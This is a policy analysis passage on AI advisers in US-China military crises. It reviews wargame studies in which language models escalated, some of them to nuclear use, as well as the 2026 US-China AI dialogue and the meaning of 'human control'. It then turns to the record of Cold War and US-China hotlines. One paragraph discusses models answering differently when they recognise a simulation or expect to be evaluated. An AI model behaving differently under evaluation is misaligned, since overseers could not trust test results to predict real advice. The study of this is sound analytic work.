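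Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They ran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training. In some runs they lowered the temperature, and in others they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, telling the model to consider risks or to think about de-escalation before acting.

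| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without these changes, the model took 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six across ten games with eight nations each. With the de-escalation instruction, it took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's default behaviour can be changed, but the evidence comes from one small model, one scenario and ten runs per change.

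A lower temperature makes a model favour its most likely answer, which helps when that answer is cautious. But if the most likely answer is a missile strike, the model will recommend the strike more consistently.

Instructions can also backfire. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the president gave three orders, ranked by importance: protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Adding these orders made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, perhaps because it gave more weight to the first two than to the third. A military would also rarely tell an adviser only to avoid escalation, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their goals.

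### Why the results differ

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games in Payne's tournament, whereas the other experiment found nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. The choice of models cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in the tournament.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. GPT-5.2 made roughly 20 choices per appearance in the tournament. If it had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, independently of earlier turns, it would do so at least once in about a third of its appearances (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The rest of the gap probably reflects the tournament's deadlines, scoring and retaliating opponent, along with the nuclear threats that Payne's figure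 seems to include. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions, with no territory to be won.

The advice also depends on the model. Jensen and colleagues asked the eight models the same questions about escalation, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers. The differences changed with the subject. GLM and Gemini both declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models on escalation. A military that tested a model only on crises could therefore misjudge how it would advise on negotiations.

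Fixed lists of answers distort results on some subjects more than others. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, often to combine listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. They chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time to suggest cooperation with conditions. Negotiators spend most of their time on conditions, so a choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" is a poor test of advice about talks with Beijing.

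### From a model's answer to a commander's order

A model may answer differently if the prompt resembles a game or a test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but they named the nations after colours, which strongly suggests one. Lamparth and colleagues reminded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only acting as military leaders, and the results did not change. Newer models may be better at recognising an exercise. A model that recognises one could recommend a strike because it treats the crisis as fiction, or it could be more cautious because it expects to be evaluated. In both cases, its answers would be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a real crisis.

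Human players also know that nobody will die in a game, so Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with experts, both playing a game, is fairer than a comparison of models with the historical record. They did not compare either group with officials in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more consistent than the models.

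In the simulations run by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, a model's choice took effect immediately. In a real headquarters, staff would edit the advice, lawyers would review it and a commander could reject it. These safeguards make a nuclear recommendation much less dangerous than a nuclear order, although automation bias and time pressure would weaken them.

A commander can also reject an option and still be influenced by it. If an adviser offers a nuclear threat, an air strike and a protest note, the air strike may look like the moderate choice. Jensen and colleagues are similarly concerned that software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could make them seem more normal.

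### When both governments use AI advisers

Knowing which model a rival uses would reveal little about the advice its commanders receive. Suppose American intelligence learned that a Chinese headquarters used the same version of DeepSeek that Jensen and colleagues tested. American analysts could download the model, but they would also need the headquarters' instructions, documents and temperature setting. Even then, they might get a different answer each time.

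Deadlines could affect both sides. If Washington gave Beijing 48 hours to end a blockade of Taiwan, both governments might ask their AI advisers what to do before time ran out. Payne's results suggest that some models would recommend much harsher action than they did in earlier tests. The evidence is limited, but either government could easily test for this effect by running the same simulated crisis with and without a deadline.

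Both governments would benefit if both AI advisers were restrained, but each may be unwilling to restrain its own first. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and Payne attributes the losses to rivals that exploited its restraint. His scoring made those losses more likely, but a defence ministry could still conclude that restraint loses. Washington also could not easily verify that Beijing had set its software to consider de-escalation, since an operator can delete that instruction in seconds.

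Each government can test its own AI adviser for consistency and try it in both English and Chinese without the other's help. But neither can learn alone how its adviser would interact with its rival's, which is one argument for joint exercises. Testing a model against a copy of itself can understate the risk of escalation. In Payne's scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in one side's homeland.

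## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By late November 2026, the two governments had affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and agreed to create an incident channel through which one government would tell the other about a serious AI-related event. According to Bessent, the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, but the evidence for that agreement is his spoken account. The governments are a long way from holding joint exercises for their AI advisers.

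### From San Francisco to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and recognised a need for formal talks on AI. Their officials held the first such talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that the officials discussed the risks of AI and its global governance, and that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. But officials did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously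 optimistic*.

The White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) reported that the two countries had not made such a declaration before.

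The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already reached much the same understanding in their unofficial talks by February 2024. The timing is consistent with the hope that Track 2 talks help governments reach agreements, but it does not prove that the experts influenced the presidents.

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and a statement by two leaders does not bind their successors as a treaty would. Chinese experts still treat the statement as a consensus between the two countries. According to aisafetychina, Sun wants to build on it by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed controls. But the list of outcomes that Beijing published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 does not include the Lima statement.

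### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question on 19 May, confirmed that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

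Washington remained interested despite the omission from the fact sheet. Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as criminal groups, and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took longer. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation.

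On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, reporting that the teams "also held dialogues" on it. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

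The table compares what each side said during 2026, including at the November meetings in Washington and Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks (May) | No mention in the White House fact sheet; Bessent spoke of talks on "AI protocols" | The presidents agreed to a dialogue between the two governments |
| AI talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
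| Incident channel (September) | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Military crises (September to November) | Pentagon: practical ways to communicate are important for reducing risk | The militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" |
| Human control (Shenzhen, November) | Bessent: SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

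The September lists match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text. Trump uses the new term for all AI, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who did not want to report a fault in a simple targeting program could therefore claim that it was not a "super intelligence" incident.

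The word "next" in both lists implies an earlier exchange, presumably the one in New York. It is less clear whether the November exchange happened. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent still described the dialogue's work in the future tense. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the governments were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

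The Korea Times said the promised exchange might simply be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI there, but accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. If their conversation was the exchange, the governments met their deadline without bringing together the specialists who would have to settle the details.

Trump and Xi may also want different things from the dialogue. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but added "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same. Xi then told him at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive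 China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi later spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI". An agreement to exchange views suits both positions because it commits neither government to any limit.

### The military working group

Beijing listed the planned military memorandum separately from its eight numbered outcomes, one of which was the AI dialogue. Defence officials discussed the memorandum in Washington on 2 and 3 November, at the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and crisis prevention. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American delegation. It reports that Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the PLA office that handles relations with foreign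 militaries, led the Chinese delegation.

The officials discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement but promised more discussions in the coming months. Officials of this rank can settle details that summits rarely do, such as who calls whom and how fast the other side should answer. They would need their superiors' approval for any restriction on weapons.

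UA.News does not mention AI in its account of the meeting. The group could still help after an AI accident, since a drone that fires because of a software fault needs to be explained as quickly as one that fires because of a pilot's mistake. But officers who had never discussed AI with their counterparts might struggle to explain what went wrong or to be believed. The two militaries already had several lines of communication, and Beijing had suspended one in August 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan.

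### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua. This was a recommendation rather than an agreement, and the account does not mention military AI.

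The English versions differ slightly. Global Times has "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as writing "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. An English-speaking official might take "safety" to mean malfunctions and "security" to mean hacking, so translators will have to settle the wording before the two sides can define an AI incident.

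The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on the American business channel CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave another version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three quotes are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report.

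Bessent was in a good position to know, since he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting and leads the American side of the AI talks. But he was speaking from memory in a television interview, and he was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Trump's account was vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

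The military agreement lacks written American confirmation. The United States had not published its own account of the talks by 20 November, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the meeting. Neither government had explained how it would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

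The public record fits two explanations. The presidents may have discussed military AI in detail, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a promise about its armed forces. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, and Bessent may have then applied it to military decisions. Either way, an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the agreement would have no Chinese text to quote.

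The same day, Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks without giving a date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Korea Times's report mentions no provision on AI. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers thus seem to have missed the chance to extend the Lima promise to Russia, as Sun had proposed in May. They could still discuss AI in the new nuclear dialogue, if it takes place.

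### What "the decision to use" leaves out

China or the United States would break its word under the Lima sentence if it built a system that launched nuclear missiles automatically once its sensors reported an attack, because no human would control the decision to use them.

But the decision to use nuclear weapons is only one step in the chain of people and machines that Qi described. AI could take over warning, assessment, planning and the delivery of the order without breaking the Lima promise. If Chinese software misidentified a satellite launch as an American attack and Xi ordered a nuclear response relying on that warning, the promise would still have been kept, because a human controlled the decision.

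The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review set a wider rule for US forces, requiring a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Informing that decision includes warning and assessment. The Lima wording does not limit how much of its warning system each government can automate.

Both governments may have wanted that freedom. Software that combines data from many sensors could give a leader more time to decide, and might prevent some false alarms. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, and argues that the two countries should agree on red lines for its use there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists red lines in nuclear command as a subject for cooperation, according to aisafetychina. Neither proposal has appeared in an official text.

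The Lima sentence also leaves out conventional weapons. It would not cover an American decision to bomb a Chinese missile base with conventional explosives, even if the base held nuclear missiles and Beijing responded by launching them. The presidents' other sentence, on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", covers conventional forces too. But each government decides for itself what is prudent and responsible, and "develop" does not clearly cover how an army uses a system it already has.

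### What "major" and "involved" could mean

Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen agreement all extend well beyond nuclear weapons, but they differ in scope. The first applies to "any" military decision, while the other two apply only to "major" actions or operations, which implies that AI may handle minor ones alone. The third covers only the launch of an operation and leaves open what AI may do after that.

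He did not define "major". A commander could measure an action by the number of weapons, the likely deaths or the importance of the target, and these tests can give different results. A single drone that sinks an empty patrol boat near Taiwan is a minor action by the first two tests, but the government that owned the boat might consider it major. The two sides could therefore agree on the sentence and still disagree about whether it applies in important cases.

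The word "involved" is weaker still, because a person can be involved in a decision without understanding it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 at least calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which gives a reviewer some grounds to object to a hasty approval. People took part at every stage when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, so the boarding would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions.

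Suppose that during a blockade of Taiwan, software at an American headquarters searches 2,000 possible targets and drafts 60 strike options. An officer has ten minutes to deal with them, or ten seconds each. That is enough time to read the target's name, find it on the map and see the software's confidence score, but not to open the satellite images or ask whether a missile unit on the list might carry nuclear warheads. The officer also never sees the 1,940 targets that the software rejected, or why it rejected them.

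If the officer approves all 60, a human has made every formal decision. The Lima promise on nuclear use does not apply, because the weapons are conventional. The officer could have refused any option, so the Pentagon could claim the AI remained under human control, as Xi asked. Bessent's conditions are met too. Yet the software has largely determined what the United States will bomb. If one of the targets is a nuclear unit, Beijing may think Washington has begun to destroy China's nuclear forces.

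Changing how the headquarters uses the software shows where Bessent's words would begin to restrict it:

| Arrangement | Humans "involved" in "any" decision | Not "autonomous" for "major" actions | Human involved when a "major" operation is "launched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer approves each strike in ten seconds | Met | Met | Met |
| Each strike goes ahead unless the officer cancels it within ten seconds | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable |
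| The officer starts the operation, then the software chooses and strikes targets all day | Probably broken | Broken if the strikes are "major" | Met |
| The software starts the operation by itself | Broken | Broken if the operation is "major" | Broken if the operation is "major" |

Only an operation that software carries out entirely by itself would clearly break all three versions of the promise, and it would break two of them only if the operation were "major". But having an officer approve each strike in ten seconds may be closer to how militaries would use AI in the near future, because commanders want speed but also want a person to take responsibility.

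Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The two governments could begin with a simple case, such as the officer with 60 options. Their answers on whether ten seconds was too short would reveal more about what each means by human control than another general statement would.

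None of the published texts provides for verification, which would be hard to add. A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer studied the target for an hour, approved the launch in ten seconds or had no part in it. A military could offer its internal logs as proof, but it would be reluctant to release them and could alter them first. A promise of human control therefore depends mainly on each government's willingness to enforce it within its own forces. It may still have some effect there, since an officer who opposed an automatic system could cite the president's promise not to build one.

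### Who can raise military AI?

Civilian officials who manage trade run the AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent heads the American side, and He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, led the Chinese delegation in New York. Their long experience negotiating with each other probably made the dialogue easier to start. But neither man commands military forces, and the PLA answers to a commission that Xi chairs, so neither could order a military to change its software or explain a strike. The connection to trade also means that other disputes, such as the one over American chip controls, could disrupt the AI talks.

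Bessent has named mostly civilian subjects for the dialogue, including keeping powerful models from non-state actors, testing models before release and having the two governments warn each other of serious incidents. "Keeping human judgment firmly in command" could extend to armed forces, and the agreed text on the incident channel does not exclude military incidents. But no published agenda for the dialogue names military AI, and the defence working group, whose members know how their forces operate, has not announced any discussion of AI.

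Neither government has said which office will answer the incident channel, and this could cause delay in an emergency. Suppose a software fault made a Chinese naval drone collide with an American destroyer. Beijing might report the collision through the incident channel because AI had caused it, or through the military's crisis line because a warship was damaged. If Chinese officials used the incident channel and the Treasury received the message, the destroyer's commander might wait a long time to hear that the collision was an accident.

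Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed before the May summit that the two countries discuss terminology and hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to aisafetychina. That would require military officers from both countries, who have so far met separately from the AI negotiators.

Only the two presidents clearly have authority over both sets of talks. They are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. They could put the Shenzhen agreement in writing there and agree to send officers to the AI dialogue. A written agreement would show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's words about "major military actions".

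## Have earlier hotlines and incident agreements worked?

A written version of the Shenzhen agreement would help in a crisis only if officials acted on it. Washington has signed many agreements meant for crises, with Moscow since 1963 and with Beijing since 1998. One way to judge them is by whether governments used them in crises, whether each side believed what the other told it, and whether either then changed its behavior.

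### Messages between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broadcast a reply to President Kennedy on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. As the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains, the first version carried typed messages instead of phone calls, because a hurriedly translated conversation could have caused misunderstandings.

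The hotline's first crisis was the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 19 messages between Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson from 5 to 10 June. Neither leader had used the line in the previous three weeks, as war approached.

One hotline exchange changed what Moscow said in public. Egypt claimed that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. Johnson denied it over the hotline, pointing out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American planes in the fighting, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the charge. Johnson's denial was easier to accept because Moscow could check it. But Kosygin did not tell him the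 result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the accusation after Moscow had dropped it.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and explained that the American forces heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The hotline was meant for messages like this, which explain a sudden military movement before the other side can misread it.

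Two days later, with Israel still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat over the hotline and pressed Israel to stop, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American officials. They consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, because leaders may reply before information from slower sources arrives. That day, for instance, a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the lunch came too late to affect the exchange.

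By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them by hotline (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). On 23 October, Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire the superpowers had negotiated. Nixon promised that the ceasefire would hold, and Brezhnev seems to have believed him until the fighting continued. The next day, in the most dangerous exchange of the war, Brezhnev used another channel to threaten to send Soviet troops alone if Washington would not join him, and the United States put its forces on higher alert. Tension eased after American pressure on Israel made the ceasefire hold.

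The 2020 article argues that leaders trusted hotline messages more because the line was private and meant for crises. This is hard to reconcile with the same researchers' earlier finding that Moscow gave the hotline no special diplomatic significance. A simpler explanation that fits both wars is that leaders believed assurances they could check, and stopped believing them when battlefield events contradicted them.

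### Accident notices and risk reduction centres

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to modernise their hotline and signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

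It is hard to credit this agreement with ending any well-known scare, because officers found the errors behind the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 without the other side's help. A notice could still have mattered in 1980 if Moscow had seen American bomber crews starting their engines and wondered why.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and opened in 1988, do more routine work than the leaders' hotline. Staff in Washington and Moscow use a separate system to exchange the notifications that arms control and confidence-building agreements require, which gives them practice with it in calm periods. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements to announce missile launches in advance have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often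 failed because the states lacked shared security interests.

The Vienna Document, a broader European arrangement for sharing information about armed forces, fits that pattern. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing this information. A launch notice requires much less of a state. The state still fires its missile, and its rival soon confirms the notice by radar.

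In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama warned President Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks reports that the warning went by "the hotline", while other accounts say it went through the cyber channel at the centres. Either way, Washington used a crisis line for a matter it considered serious. The warning's effect is unclear. Russian hackers had already stolen emails damaging to the Democrats, and Moscow denied responsibility. No successful attack on the vote count came to light, but outsiders cannot tell whether Putin had planned one and called it off.

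### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) has the strongest record of changing conduct. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The two governments signed INCSEA on 25 May 1972. It bans simulated attacks, requires ships that follow a rival's vessels to keep a safe distance, and requires each side to give notice of dangerous activities at sea.

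Two years after the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from about 100 a year to 40, according to a retired American admiral cited in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012). During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships operated in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

The navies also kept talking when relations worsened. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the US Navy's top officer considered postponing the annual review meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress for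 violations. The Americans went, but skipped the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks.

Protests sometimes had quick results. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation, and the United States protested under INCSEA. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) recounts that the commander of the American Pacific Fleet later summed up the message as "cut it out" and added "and they did". Navy Secretary John Lehman also said in 1983 that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained.

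INCSEA did not stop harassment when a government wanted it. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea, in a dispute over whether the American ships could sail through Soviet territorial waters. In April 2016 Russian attack planes repeatedly flew close to the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once within an estimated 30 feet. The two sides reaffirmed the agreement two months later, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). They were still holding consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

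### The American and Chinese versions

On 19 January 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which provided for annual talks on safety at sea and in the air. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release.

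The two governments used the MMCA only later, for a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December. By then, Washington had publicly called the flight lawful, and Beijing had publicly called American surveillance near its coast a threat. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that the wider programme of military contacts stopped for more than a year.

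The MMCA did not end the interference either. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American ocean surveillance ship, and two of them stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Only one of the five belonged to the Chinese navy. The others were two civilian patrol ships and two cargo vessels, and Pedrozo points out that an agreement between navies would not have covered them.

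Telephone contact was also unreliable. The Pentagon and China's defence ministry opened a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 Beijing suspended military contacts, including the MMCA meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing refused. Chinese officials later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

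Xi agreed to restore the military channels when he met Biden in November 2023, but the two sides made little use of the reopened line, according to UA.News. In August 2026 the commanders of US forces in the Pacific and of China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, met in Canada. It was the two commands' first in-person meeting in two years, and the new crisis working group met in Washington shortly afterward.

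The 2015 cyber agreement had a more ambiguous record. That September, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for urgent cases. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had started in 2014. The agreement therefore could not have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

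### Why the records differ

Doshi (2020), in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, judges most arrangements between Washington and Beijing to be substantially weaker than the American–Soviet ones they copy. The two maritime agreements illustrate the gap:

| | INCSEA (1972) | MMCA (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Naval leaders on behalf of the two governments | The two defence ministries |
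| Rules for encounters | In the agreement | Memoranda in 2014 and 2015 added detailed rules |
| Signals between ships | The two navies created a special system in the first year | None; both navies later adopted a regional code |
| Complaints | Navies contacted each other quietly through attachés | Talks are confidential, but accusations often appear in public first |
| Bad relations | Cold War reviews continued, with one six-month delay | Beijing has repeatedly broken off contacts |

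Some of these weaknesses come from the drafting, and the 2014 and 2015 memoranda addressed part of that problem. But dangerous encounters have continued despite the better rules. Andrew Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon* notes that both the MMCA and the 2014 memorandum lack enforcement processes. INCSEA also depended on each navy disciplining its own crews, so each side's willingness to do that matters more than an agreement's wording.

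Redden and Saunders argue that the Soviet Union and China differed mainly in their motives. Moscow wanted INCSEA partly because it feared that a collision could escalate, while Chinese leaders, they argue, saw that risk as limited and manageable. The Soviet Union and the United States had also been through the Cuban missile crisis and had lost aircraft and crews in encounters at sea. The 2001 collision killed one pilot and ended in a negotiated release, which could have taught Beijing that such crises are survivable.

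It also mattered that American and Soviet surveillance was symmetrical. By 1972 both superpowers were following each other's fleets across the oceans, so a rule that protected one side's surveillance ships protected the other's. Off China, the United States did most of the surveillance. Beijing objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast and uses harassment to make it harder and riskier. A rule that made surveillance flights safer would therefore work against Beijing's aim.

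This imbalance may be shrinking. Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012 that China's attitude might change over the next 10 to 15 years, or by 2022 to 2027, as its navy grew and operated farther from home. Pedrozo opposed a U.S.–China INCSEA partly because China then had no aircraft carriers and the agreement would have treated its navy as an equal. China has since built carriers, so that objection is now much weaker, but his point about civilian vessels still applies.

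The person who answers must also have authority. In the mid-1980s, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral at an INCSEA review admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. The reviews were private, so he did not have to admit this publicly. China's defence minister does not command its forces, so even if Wei had taken Austin's call, he might have had to consult others before promising anything. The article also argues that an accord signed by one Chinese ministry does not bind the whole government.

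Beijing has often withheld contact when Washington offended it, above all over Taiwan. Refusing a call sends a political message, but it also leaves the two militaries without a way to explain an accident at a tense moment. Other governments have also withheld contact. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the 1985 INCSEA review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea left South Korea's calls on their border hotline unanswered for almost two years from February 2016. The American–Soviet naval talks were unusual because both governments mostly kept them going despite such quarrels.

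### What a quiet record can prove

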